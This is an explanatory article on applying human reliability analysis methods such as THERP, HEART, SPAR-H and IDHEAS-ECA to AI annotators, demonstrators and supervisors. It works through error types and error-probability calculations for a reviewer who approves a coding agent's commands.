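# Applying human reliability analysis to people who supervise and label AI

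## Human reliability analysis and the people who supervise AI

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of methods for working out how people can fail at a task and how likely each failure is. Engineers and psychologists developed it for nuclear weapons and then for nuclear power stations, and analysts have since used it in the oil industry and air traffic control. A plant's designers can calculate how often a pump or a valve will fail, but the plant also depends on people who read gauges and follow procedures, and a risk estimate that leaves them out will be too low.

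AI systems also depend on people, who label examples, show a system how to do a job, or watch it at work and step in when it goes wrong. Developers train AI on what these people produce, so mistakes in that work can end up in the system's behaviour. Little research applies HRA directly to these people. Most of the relevant HRA research is about people who do similar work elsewhere, such as operators who scan displays for abnormal readings or maintenance staff who check one another's work.

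### From weapons to reactors

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, dates the first human reliability analysis (HRA) to the 1950s, when Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. Alan Swain, the Sandia psychologist who shaped the field, presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a symposium in 1962. In *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, Boring (2012) calls it the first formal HRA method.

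A year later, Swain (1963) set out its five steps in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*. The analyst defines the system failure that matters, lists the human operations that could contribute to it, predicts an error rate for each, works out how those errors would affect the system, and recommends changes. The analyst then repeats the steps until the remaining risk is acceptable. Swain conceded that the steps were not basically new, since reliability engineers already did the same for hardware.

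Swain and a colleague, H. E. Guttmann, next did the human reliability analysis for WASH-1400, the 1975 government study of accident risks in American commercial reactors. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the subject urgent. Swain and Guttmann (1980) published their methods and error figures in draft as *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final version appeared in 1983. The refined THERP became central to American reactor regulation. Dozens of other methods have followed, but Boring, in *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP*, observed that researchers still benchmark newer ones against THERP.

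In a nuclear plant, HRA is part of a probabilistic risk assessment. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, takes the core of such an assessment from the NRC's three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Analysts draw the possible course of an accident as a tree that branches wherever something can either work or fail. They use engineering knowledge to estimate the chance that a pump fails, and HRA to estimate the chance that an operator fails to act. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start once in 100 demands, and the operator who should then start the spare by hand fails to do so 3 times in 1,000. Ignoring faults in the spare, the plant loses its cooling in about 3 of every 100,000 demands (0.01 × 0.003 = 0.00003).

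A *performance shaping factor* is a condition, such as time pressure or poor training, that raises or lowers an operator's error probability. Boring found that methods consider anywhere from one to 50 of these factors. Swain and Guttmann attributed most errors in a well-organised workplace to the situation and few to the person. When they looked into why maintenance staff ignored a written procedure, they nearly always found that it was inconvenient to use. An HRA analyst would likewise ask why annotators have stopped opening a labelling guide.

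### What an error probability counts

The central number in HRA is the *human error probability* (HEP), which is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Someone who wrongly labels 3 posts out of 1,000 has an HEP of 0.003 on that task and a reliability of 1 − 0.003, or 0.997. Boring gives typical HEPs between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for skilled actions.

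The division is simple, but it requires knowing what the task was, how many opportunities for error there were, and what the right answer was.

Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action that falls outside the limits a system can tolerate, so the same act may be an error in one job and harmless in another. For example, an annotator who marks a rude joke as abusive has made an error only if the labelling rules exempt jokes.

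Opportunities for error are easy to miscount. Suppose only 20 of those 1,000 posts contained a threat, and all 3 errors were threats the annotator missed. The HEP is still 0.003 over all posts, but the HEP for missing a threat, the error that matters, is 3/20, or 0.15, fifty times as high. Opportunities are even harder to count for people who watch a system at work, because their opportunities are the times the system did something that needed stopping, and a log of interventions includes only the ones they caught.

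An inspector can check whether a valve in a power station is open or shut, but the only evidence of whether an AI output is right may be another person's opinion. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a work on people who check AI outputs, explains that if the checkers' reliability is unknown, a single human label per output generally cannot establish how accurate the AI is. Repeated labels or an expert's ruling can help, at extra cost. The lack of a known right answer also makes it hard to measure the checkers' own reliability.

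Some tasks have no single right answer. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a measurement, consisting of a true value plus error, and accept that for hate speech or sentiment the true value may differ between annotators. Disagreement then need not mean that anyone erred, and errors cannot be counted for the HEP until someone decides whose answer counts as correct. Agreement between annotators is weaker evidence, and developers often do not report it either. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), most of the major papers on training from human feedback omit agreement figures. Low agreement on a factual question would prove some labels wrong, though high agreement would not prove them right, because annotators can share a mistake.

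The nuclear figures are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. Swain and Guttmann based most of them on related tasks or their own judgement, so they published ranges. An entry of 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02) meant that their best estimate was 0.01, with about a 10% chance that the true value lay outside the range.

### Annotators, demonstrators and supervisors

An *annotator* labels, rates or compares examples or model outputs that developers use to train or test an AI system. Chew and colleagues describe a simple annotation job, marking factual claims as true, false or unverifiable. In one of their examples, an annotator correctly marks as true the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, but later marks the same claim false. The annotator's knowledge hasn't changed, but they may be tired or distracted.

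A *demonstrator* performs a task so that a system can learn by imitation. For example, a worker might use a remote control to make a robot arm repeatedly move a cup from a table to a shelf while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements.

An *intervening supervisor* watches or approves a system's actions and can stop, correct or take over from it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. According to the paper, a supervisor may also halt a process or pass a decision to someone more senior, and needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. HRA analysts would recognise both requirements from their work on control rooms.

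Human supervision of AI systems is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. For the same volume of work, people reviewing the first system would have about a third more opportunities to make a mistake.

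One person can fill more than one role. The radiologist who rewrites a sentence is supervising. If the software's supplier later trains on the rewritten report, the radiologist has also given a demonstration, perhaps without knowing it.

### How a person's work reaches a policy

A *policy* is the rule a system learns in training for choosing its actions or outputs. For example, a robot's policy turns camera images into movements, and a chatbot's policy turns the conversation so far into a reply.

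Labels often affect the policy indirectly. In the usual arrangement, which *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* summarises, annotators compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. Developers use these judgements to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs, and then adjust the policy so that its outputs score higher. The annotators see only a sample of what the reward model will score. If they tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model can apply that preference to questions that no annotator read. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but the annotators' preferences still shape the policy.

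Developers can also use labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. They use classifiers as safety filters around a chatbot, to catch harmful requests or replies. Wrong labels then change what the filter blocks, even if the chatbot's own policy stays the same.

Human errors reach the policy more directly through demonstrations. In imitation learning, developers adjust the policy until its action in each recorded situation resembles the demonstrator's. Unless someone screens the recordings, the policy learns the demonstrator's faults along with the skill. For example, a worker who always knocks the cup against the edge of the shelf teaches the robot to do the same.

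Developers can train on both a supervisor's corrections and the actions the supervisor let pass. When a supervisor corrects an action, developers can store the situation and the correction as a demonstration for exactly the point where the policy went wrong. If they also count every action the supervisor let pass as acceptable, a missed error enters the training data as approval. A supervisor who looked away for ten seconds then looks the same in the record as one who watched closely and agreed. Where developers do not train on these records, a missed error harms only the case at hand, as it would in a plant.

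### Errors that a system can learn

The basic difference between supervising AI and operating a control room is how far an error can spread. An operator who turns the wrong switch does so in one plant on one occasion. When a supervisor's error enters training, the system may learn it and repeat it long afterwards, in every similar case and every copy of the software. Chew and colleagues note that a single mislabelled example can propagate into a model's errors.

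The contrast between plant errors and labelling errors is only partial. Errors in a plant can last. Swain and Guttmann point out that if a technician leaves a safety component out of service after maintenance, it stays that way until someone discovers it or another change in the plant reveals it. HRA has a class for such latent failures, which Bye classifies as type A. Even so, a valve left shut does not cause other valves to shut. Many labelling errors have no effect worth measuring, because one bad label in a very large set may not change the policy. Swain and Guttmann called harmless errors of this sort "no-cost errors". Their example was a cup of coffee spilled on the floor instead of the control panel, and they wanted plants to treat the spill as a warning.

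*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) briefly discusses the people who train AI. One of its three challenges for HRA is how AI changes the human role, including in systems where people no longer make the decisions but give feedback that improves the AI over time. Because such a system learns by trial and error, Skogstad and colleagues thought it unlikely to appear in industries with a potential for major accidents, and so unlikely to appear "where an HRA would be applied". They added in brackets that an analysis of the trainer's reliability "could in itself be interesting". Their reasoning is based on where HRA is usually applied and gives no grounds for thinking that the methods would fail on an annotator.

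Most other research combining the two fields uses AI to support HRA, rather than applying HRA to AI oversight. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys AI tools that detect operators' errors or monitor their mental state. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) examines language models as assistants to HRA analysts. Bye comes closer to AI oversight by asking whether traditional HRA suits the people in human-AI teams, but considers teams that run a reactor.

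Two questions remain for anyone who wants to use HRA on the people behind AI systems. The first is which of their errors most distort what a system learns. An HEP cannot settle this by itself, because it gives a harmless error the same weight as one that the system will repeat. The second is whether published error rates hold for AI oversight. Moving rates from one setting to another was a problem from the start. The data bank that Swain used in 1963 multiplied laboratory error rates by roughly 0.008 before applying them to field work, a correction of more than a hundredfold between two groups doing nominally similar tasks.

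## Types of human error in labelling, demonstrating and intervening

An annotator who marks a threat as harmless may have pressed the wrong key, forgotten a rule, misunderstood what counts as a threat, or let a chatbot choose the answer. A single human error probability for missed threats does not distinguish between these causes. Psychologists and accident investigators do, because errors with different causes tend to need different remedies.

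There is no standard way to classify human errors. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, reviewed models of human behaviour for robot safety and found no widely used classification. The main schemes sort errors by the person's intention, how the action looks from outside, the kind of thinking behind it, or how far up the organisation its causes lie.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

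A *slip* is an unintended action. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, drew on about 1,000 incidents, including 200 from his own collection. A driver who means to go to the fish shop, for example, misses the turning because the route is almost the same as the way home, and drives home instead. Norman called this a capture error, because the more practised routine takes over. In a mode error, the person misjudges what state a machine is in. Norman described a text editor in which typing "edit" at the wrong moment destroyed the whole manuscript and disabled the undo command. Annotators could make mode errors if the 1 key meant "safe" in one task and "unsafe" in the next.

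In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason calls an error a *slip* or a *lapse* if the person intended to act but the action did not go as planned, and a *mistake* if the action went as planned but the plan was wrong for the goal. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) distinguishes slips, which are errors of movement such as typing the wrong number, from lapses, which are usually failures of memory. Other sources don't always follow this distinction. Norman counted forgotten intentions as slips, and *Understanding human failure*, a 2012 guidance sheet for British building sites, lists forgetting to switch on the kettle as a slip but forgetting to nail down a joist as a lapse.

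A *violation* is a deliberate departure from the rules. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, violations are rarely sabotage and usually come from wanting to get the job done efficiently. HSE warns that people often misinterpret mistakes caused by poor training as violations. An annotator who uses a chatbot without knowing the rules forbid it has made a mistake.

The table applies the four classes to the three roles, with invented examples.

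| | Annotator | Demonstrator | Intervening supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Presses the key for "safe" when meaning "unsafe" | Opens the robot's gripper too soon and drops the cup | Clicks "approve" when meaning "reject" |
| Lapse | Forgets the guideline that exempts quoted insults | Leaves out a step after an interruption | Means to come back to a suspicious action and forgets |
| Mistake | Thinks that any mention of violence counts as a threat | Wrongly believes that glasses should be lifted by the rim | Accepts a wrong dose because it looks normal |
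| Violation | Has a chatbot choose the labels, against the rules | Skips a required check to meet a quota | Approves a batch unread to clear the queue |

Chatbots have made it much easier for people to violate the rules by having a machine do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding by Veselovsky and colleagues that 34% of participants on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid tasks, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The rate may be lower for labels that take one click, where a chatbot saves less effort, but people may also under-report something they know is forbidden. Researchers have tried disabling copy and paste, showing the questions as images and giving explicit instructions, which reduce the practice but don't end it.

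### What the error looks like from outside

An observer can classify an error by what the person did, without knowing what they intended. The simplest scheme has two classes, *omission* (failing to do what was required) and *commission* (doing something that was not required). A supervisor who lets a harmful action through makes an error of omission, and one who stops a harmless action makes an error of commission. Either error could result from a slip, a mistake or a violation.

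James Reason considers omissions the most common type of error, because a person can leave out a necessary action when planning the work, holding the plan in memory, carrying it out or checking it. Inspectors are more likely to miss a defect when they have been interrupted, are tired or hurried, do not expect a problem there, or have just found another nearby. A radiologist checking an AI-written report could miss an error because they had just found another one close to it.

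Norman objected that terms like omission and commission do not help explain what went wrong in the person's head. In demonstrations, though, the outward form of an error also matters, because the policy copies it. Askarpour describes a more detailed list by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, which includes repeating an action, leaving it out, doing it too early or too late, reversing the order of two actions, and inserting one that belongs elsewhere. An analyst could check a recording of a robot demonstration against this list without interviewing the worker.

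A recording of a demonstration may not be enough to decide what a robot should learn. A worker who puts a cup away without wiping it may have forgotten, or may have decided to save time. *OntoPret* (2025), a framework for helping machines interpret human behaviour, treats the difference between a slip and a deliberate violation as crucial to how a machine should respond.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

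Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, distinguished three levels of performance. At the *skill-based* level, the person performs a practised action without conscious attention and cannot describe how they control it. At the *rule-based* level, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which they can usually state. At the *knowledge-based* level, no stored rule fits, so the person has to form a plan from their understanding of how the system works.

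Slips and lapses belong mainly to the skill-based level, and Reason divides mistakes between the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease makes a rule-based mistake, while a junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment makes a knowledge-based one. An annotator might make a rule-based mistake by applying a sound rule about insults to a news report that only quotes one, or a knowledge-based mistake when faced with an entirely new kind of scam.

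An annotator's typical errors probably change with practice. A newcomer consults the guide and may misread it, while someone who has labelled 20,000 posts hardly thinks about the easy ones and is more prone to slips. Rasmussen acknowledged that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based performance is blurred and depends on training and attention. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of human error research for people who study spreadsheets, adds that people without considerable expertise lack the well-developed rules that the scheme assumes. That would apply to many new annotators.

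Supervisors of AI are most likely to need to work at the knowledge-based level when a system fails in a way nobody foresaw. Rasmussen quotes operators at Three Mile Island, who had to shift to this level during the 1979 accident. One told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge in light of the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for their situation. A supervisor with a checklist of known AI failures could get stuck in the same way.

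### Causes further up the organisation

*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS; Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) classifies causes beyond the person who made the error. The scheme grew out of more than 300 American naval aviation accidents and has four levels. The lowest covers unsafe acts, both errors and violations. Above it are the preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue or poor teamwork, then unsafe supervision, and finally organisational influences such as budgets, work schedules and incentives.

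In HFACS, "supervision" means managing the crew. Someone who watches an AI system and steps in is doing front-line work, like a pilot, so their errors belong at the lowest level. If a manager gives that person too many systems to watch, that error belongs two levels higher.

Shappell and Wiegmann cite estimates that human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, but think blaming the pilot explains little. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades while its crew were dealing with a burnt-out indicator light. The altitude hold had disconnected, and nobody was watching the altitude. An investigator using HFACS would ask why the crew had not divided the work, and whether their managers had trained them to do so.

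The scheme is particularly useful for analysing violations. Shappell and Wiegmann distinguish exceptional violations, which are out of character and which management does not condone, from routine ones, which are habitual and which management often tolerates. Investigators who find a routine violation have to look for the people who are not enforcing the rule. Suppose half of a labelling team uses chatbots, the team leader knows, and the firm pays so little per item that nobody could earn a living by reading each one properly. Dismissing one annotator would leave those conditions in place.

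### Why the same wrong label can need different remedies

In *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022) applied part of this psychology to annotators who, during a disaster, sort social media posts into categories such as infrastructure damage and donations. They used two classes of error, slips and mistakes.

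Suppose an annotator labels a post appealing for donations as infrastructure damage. If they have seen too few appeals to know what belongs in that category, the error is a mistake, and Pandey and colleagues recommend more examples, including near misses. If they know the categories well but have just labelled a long run of damage reports, "damage" may come to mind first, and the error is a slip. The researchers think further training in the categories is unlikely to help with slips, because the annotator's knowledge is already correct. They suggest changing the order of the posts so that no category dominates a stretch of work, and they went on to test this.

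HSE likewise advises industry that training is the key to avoiding mistakes but cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which call for better design. For annotators, better design might mean moving the "safe" and "unsafe" keys further apart, adding an undo button, or displaying an easily forgotten rule beside the item. For violations, *Understanding human failure* recommends practical rules, explanations of why the rules exist, less time pressure, and more monitoring.

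It is hard to tell which remedy a particular error needs, because a wrong label looks the same whatever caused it. Researchers on spreadsheet errors met this problem earlier, even though a spreadsheet holds much more information than a label. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* argues that failures of planning and memory leave few traces in the finished file, and *Thinking is Bad* points out that someone would have to test whether the intention-based classes can be used reliably on finished work.

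To collect more evidence during the work, developers can ask annotators to explain some of their answers, or show them the same item again a week later. A slip will often disappear the second time, whereas someone who has misunderstood the category will probably repeat the error. Some cases will still be unclear, and HSE cautions that an error may have several causes and fit no single class.

### Error and disagreement

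A slip is an action that differs from what the person intended, so annotators can recognise their own slips even in matters of taste. Calling a judgement a mistake requires a known right answer. HRA assumes there is one, but many value judgements have no known right answer. For example, an annotator with an unusual opinion on which of two replies is kinder has not necessarily made a mistake.

Chew and colleagues, who treat a label as a measurement, offer a way to separate error from disagreement. In the simplest version of their model,

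Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here Y is the label an annotator gives, μ is the true label, β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's stable tendencies, and σ is temporary noise, such as the effect of tiredness. Most labels are categories rather than quantities, so in practice the sum sets the probability that the annotator chooses correctly. For subjective tasks, μ becomes μ + δ, where δ is the annotator's own settled interpretation of the item. If one annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, only the version without δ counts one of them as wrong. Annotators can still be wrong by their own standard, for example if they consider sarcasm offensive but keep failing to notice it.

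Chew and colleagues tried the model on a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators also wrote explanations. Two months later they judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written what. This let the researchers count errors in two ways.

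When Chew and colleagues compared labels with the group's consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When they counted as errors only the answers that annotators themselves later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators also differed much more under this second measure, with a standard deviation of 1.19 on the model's scale, against 0.30 under the consensus. They concluded that individual readings explained this task better than a single shared truth.

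The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The ninefold difference partly results from how the researchers defined ambiguity. They called an item ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and such items are bound to produce more departures from a consensus. Four annotators are too few to show how much annotators in general differ. The researchers estimated passing noise by scoring each label in two ways, not by having people do the task twice, so the estimate provides little evidence about fatigue. Chew and colleagues also concede that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. The study better supports the narrower claim that the choice of standard can reverse which items look error-prone.

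That choice also affects the remedy. If annotators are missing a single correct answer, Chew and colleagues suggest clearer guidelines for difficult items, screening and calibration for annotators who are consistently inaccurate, and shorter sessions to reduce momentary errors. If annotators hold different but defensible views, they suggest recruiting a range of people and keeping the disagreement in the data.

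### Random and systematic errors

These classes all describe how an error came about, but a training algorithm normally receives the labels without that history. It can still pick up whether the wrong labels are random or *systematic*, meaning that they recur in the same direction on the same kind of item.

Slips can be systematic, as mistakes can. Reason calls the randomness of errors a myth. When attention or knowledge falls short, people default to a response that is frequent and familiar in that setting, and about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. Similarly, an annotator who has marked the last 50 posts as harmless may mark the next one the same way out of habit, even though it contains a threat. If most posts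 are harmless, most such slips will be threats marked as harmless.

Mistakes and violations both vary in how systematic they are. If each annotator misunderstands a guideline differently, their errors may partly cancel out across the dataset, whereas a misleading guideline will bias everyone's labels in the same direction. An annotator who clicks at random to finish early adds noise, but annotators who all consult the same chatbot will tend to repeat its errors, and their labels will agree with one another.

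## Calculating the chance that a supervisor fails

After identifying how a supervisor can fail, an analyst can use HRA methods to estimate how often that will happen. Four methods cover most of the range: THERP, the oldest; HEART, a quick method for use in any industry; SPAR-H, a simplified method for American reactor analysts; and IDHEAS-ECA, which the NRC introduced in 2022.

An analyst can apply all four methods to the same invented case. A company lets a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, work on its servers. A reviewer reads each command the agent wants to run and clicks "approve" or "reject". It is late in a long session, and the commands arrive faster than the reviewer can comfortably read them. Nearly all are harmless, but occasionally one would do serious damage, such as deleting customer records. The relevant HEP is the share of damaging commands that the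 reviewer approves. None of the four methods has a rate for this exact task, so the analyst has to use the rate for the most similar task.

### THERP: a tree of steps

In THERP, the analyst splits the task into steps and draws them as a tree that branches into success and failure at each step. Our reviewer has to read the whole command, recognise the danger and click "reject". Suppose the chances of failing at these steps are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.003. The reviewer fails overall by failing at any one of them, so the analyst adds up the three failing branches:

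0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.003) ≈ 0.100

Those three rates are made up, but in a power station the analyst would take such rates from the handbook's tables and then adjust them for stress and skill. The tables cover jobs such as reading a meter, operating a valve or following a written procedure. In the table on checking other people's work, Swain and Guttmann put the chance of missing an error in a routine check at 0.1 with written materials to check against, and 0.2 without. To save time, an analyst could use one of those figures for the reviewer instead of working through the tree.

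Swain and Guttmann based their figures on expert opinion and on data from nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries, military records, field studies and laboratory experiments with artificial tasks. They thought the figures were good enough to compare equipment or procedures within a plant, and to make rough comparisons between plants. These are more modest uses than predicting how many errors a particular crew will make.

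The analyst then allows for *recovery*, the chance that someone or something catches the error before it does harm. The tree helps here because a safeguard usually works on only some branches. Suppose the company adds an "Are you sure?" box after every approval, and it catches nine out of ten wrong clicks. The reviewer's overall failure rate falls only from 0.100 to 0.098, because wrong clicks cause few of the failures. A warning beside any command that touches customer records would help with both reading and recognising. If it caught half of those failures, the overall rate would drop to about 0.05.

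### HEART: a generic rate and its multipliers

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, needs no tree. The analyst picks the closest of nine generic task types, each with its own error rate, and then picks from a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it should raise the error rate. The analyst also judges what proportion of that maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

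HEP = G × Π [(M − 1) × P + 1]

G is the generic rate, M is a condition's multiplier and P is the assessed proportion. The symbol Π means that the analyst works out the bracket for each condition and multiplies the results.

*Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the full tables. The error rates run from 0.55, for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed, down to 0.00002, for responding to a system that already interprets its own state accurately. A "fairly simple task performed rapidly or given scant attention" has a rate of 0.09 (range 0.06 to 0.13). That seems a reasonable description of approving commands late in a long session. The multiplier for a shortage of time to detect and correct errors is 11. If the analyst judges that a fifth of the full effect applies, the multiplier becomes (11 − 1)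 × 0.2 + 1 = 3, and the HEP is 0.09 × 3 = 0.27. By this estimate, the reviewer would approve about one in four damaging commands.

A different judgement about the proportion gives a very different answer:

| Assessed proportion of time shortage | Bracket | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.99 |

Two sensible analysts could easily choose 0.1 and 0.4 for this proportion, and their estimates of the chance of failure would then differ by a factor of 2.5. Aghaei and colleagues criticise HEART for giving analysts no concrete help with this step and largely ignoring how credible their judgement is. In their study of electricians cutting the power to a line before maintenance, they asked experts for a judgement and how sure they were of it, then combined the two. This makes better use of the experts' doubts,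 but the proportion is still a matter of opinion.

The choice of task type can matter even more. A person who has reviewed thousands of commands might call the work a routine, highly practised task needing little skill, which has a rate of 0.02. Another, who has seen how cryptic a damaging command can look, might call it a complex task needing a high level of comprehension, which has a rate of 0.16. Multiplying by the same bracket of 3 gives 0.06 for the first choice and 0.48 for the second.

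Multiplying 0.09 by 3 for shortage of time may also count the reviewer's hurry twice, because 0.09 is already a rate for tasks done rapidly. An analyst who objected on those grounds would drop the condition and report 0.09.

The length of the session hardly affects the result. HEART's multiplier for highly repetitive, undemanding work is 1.1 for the first half hour and 1.05 after that. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016), a review of the method, likewise puts the multiplier for boredom at about 1.4, compared with about 11 for time pressure. If these estimates are right, the company would gain more by slowing the agent down than by shortening the session. The review also proposes two new conditions that would apply to many reviewers, distraction and time of day. Distraction has a multiplier of up to 4. Time of day has a multiplier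 of 2.4 between the best hour, around four in the afternoon, and the worst, around three in the morning.

Williams (1988), in *A data-based method for assessing and reducing human error*, based the method on about forty years of experiments on human performance. Error rates varied greatly between studies, but the relative effect of a given condition varied much less. This is why the formula applies multipliers to a generic error rate, and it suggests that the multipliers should apply to new kinds of work better than the generic rates do.

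The later review by Bell and Williams is weaker support than it seems. They reviewed about 25,000 papers, found 180 with usable error data, and judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit to keep unchanged. But they kept a condition if there was new evidence for it or no new evidence against it, and some conditions had hardly been studied in thirty years. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his firm partly funded the review.

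### SPAR-H: two base rates and eight factors

The analyst has fewer choices to make in SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis method. In the first of five steps set out in NRC guidance, the analyst decides whether the task is diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it), action (carrying out a known procedure), or both. The base error rate is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each factor has a few fixed levels with their own multipliers, whereas HEART lets the analyst choose any proportion between 0 and 1. Unlike HEART's conditions, some of these levels lower the error rate, for example when there is plenty of time.

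Judging a command counts as diagnosis, which has a base human error probability (HEP) of 0.01. If the reviewer has barely enough time, this is multiplied by 10, giving 0.1. Clicking the button counts as an action, and its HEP of 0.001 adds almost nothing to the total.

This matches the THERP figure for a checker with written materials, but the agreement is not independent evidence that 0.1 is right, because many of SPAR-H's multipliers came from THERP. Expert judgement filled the gaps. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, reconstructed this history because SPAR-H's official documents did not explain where the multipliers came from.

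Simple multiplication can produce impossible results. Suppose the reviewer also has a poor interface (multiplier 10) and moderately complex commands (multiplier 2). The combined multiplier is 10 × 10 × 2 = 200, and 0.01 × 200 is 2, which cannot be a probability. HEART has the same problem, and its users simply cap the answer at 1. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors:

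HEP = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

N is the base rate and F is the combined multiplier. With N = 0.01 and F = 200, the HEP is 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. The correction multiplies the odds of failure by F instead of the probability, so odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99. The HEP stays below 1 however large F gets.

Because the correction applies only when there are three or more adverse factors, adding a third can lower the estimated chance of failure. With only the time shortage and the poor interface, the analyst does not apply the correction, and the HEP is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which means certain failure. If the commands are also more complex, the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.67. An analyst who used the correction throughout would get 0.50 for two adverse factors and 0.67 for three, so the estimate would at least rise with the added factor.

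### IDHEAS-ECA: mental functions and time

The NRC built IDHEAS-ECA (Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment) around five mental functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The analyst estimates the chance of failure for each function that the task needs. Our reviewer has to notice which records the command affects, understand that it would delete them, decide to refuse, and click the right button. The analyst leaves out coordination because there is no second team.

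Each of these estimates starts from a base rate. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the NRC's supporting data tables, in which base rates depend on how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Two entries seem especially relevant to someone who has just approved 200 harmless commands. The chance that an operator dismisses critical data is 0.0016 if the operator has no mistaken expectation and 0.25 if one has already formed. Both figures are expert judgements, not counts of real errors.

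Other conditions, such as distraction or fatigue, then raise the base rates. SPAR-H and HEART multiply the effects of these conditions, whereas IDHEAS-ECA mostly adds them. If one condition triples the error rate and another quadruples it, multiplying gives 12 times the base rate, while adding the two increases (2 + 3) to the original 1 gives 6 times. The difference is large enough that the NRC paid another laboratory, Pacific Northwest, to examine the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA combines conditions.

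Time also gets a calculation of its own. The analyst estimates how long the task takes and how long the person has, both with some spread, and works out the chance that the first exceeds the second. Calling that chance T and the chance of a mental failure C, the overall result is:

HEP = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − T)

Suppose the reviewer's chances of failing at detection, understanding, decision and action are 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001, which makes C about 0.05. Suppose also that the reviewer needs 20 seconds per command on average, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, and that the software approves anything left unanswered for 30 seconds. If the times are normally distributed, T is about 0.11 and the HEP is 0.15. Extending the limit to 40 seconds cuts T to 0.006 and the HEP to 0.056, with no change in the reviewer's skill.

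This scheme separates being rushed from running out of time. A reviewer with 40 seconds may still feel hurried and read carelessly, and the analyst would include that in C. HEART covers both problems with a single condition, shortage of time.

### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer misses 27% of damaging commands, adding a second with the same miss rate would cut the share missed to about 7% (0.27 × 0.27), but only if the two fail independently. The second reviewer may see that the first has already approved a command and read it less carefully. Even if neither sees the other's decision, both may have learned from the same guide that a certain kind of command is safe.

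THERP allows for this with five levels of *dependence*. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that one formula covers all five:

chance that the second fails, given that the first has failed = a + (1 − a) × N

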